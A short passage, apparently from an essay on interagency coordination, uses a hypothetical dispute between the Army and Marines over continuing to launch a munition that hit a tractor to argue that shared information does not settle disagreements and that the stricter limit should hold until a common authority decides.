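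The practices are less useful when agencies understand each other and still disagree. Suppose the Army wants to keep launching the munition after it hits a tractor, and the Marines want to stop. Good collaboration would give both services the pictures, the software version and the error rate, but it wouldn't determine who was right. Each service can decide for itself if they operate in different regions. But if they launch over the same farms, people there face the combined risk, so both services should follow the stricter limit until an official with authority over both decides.
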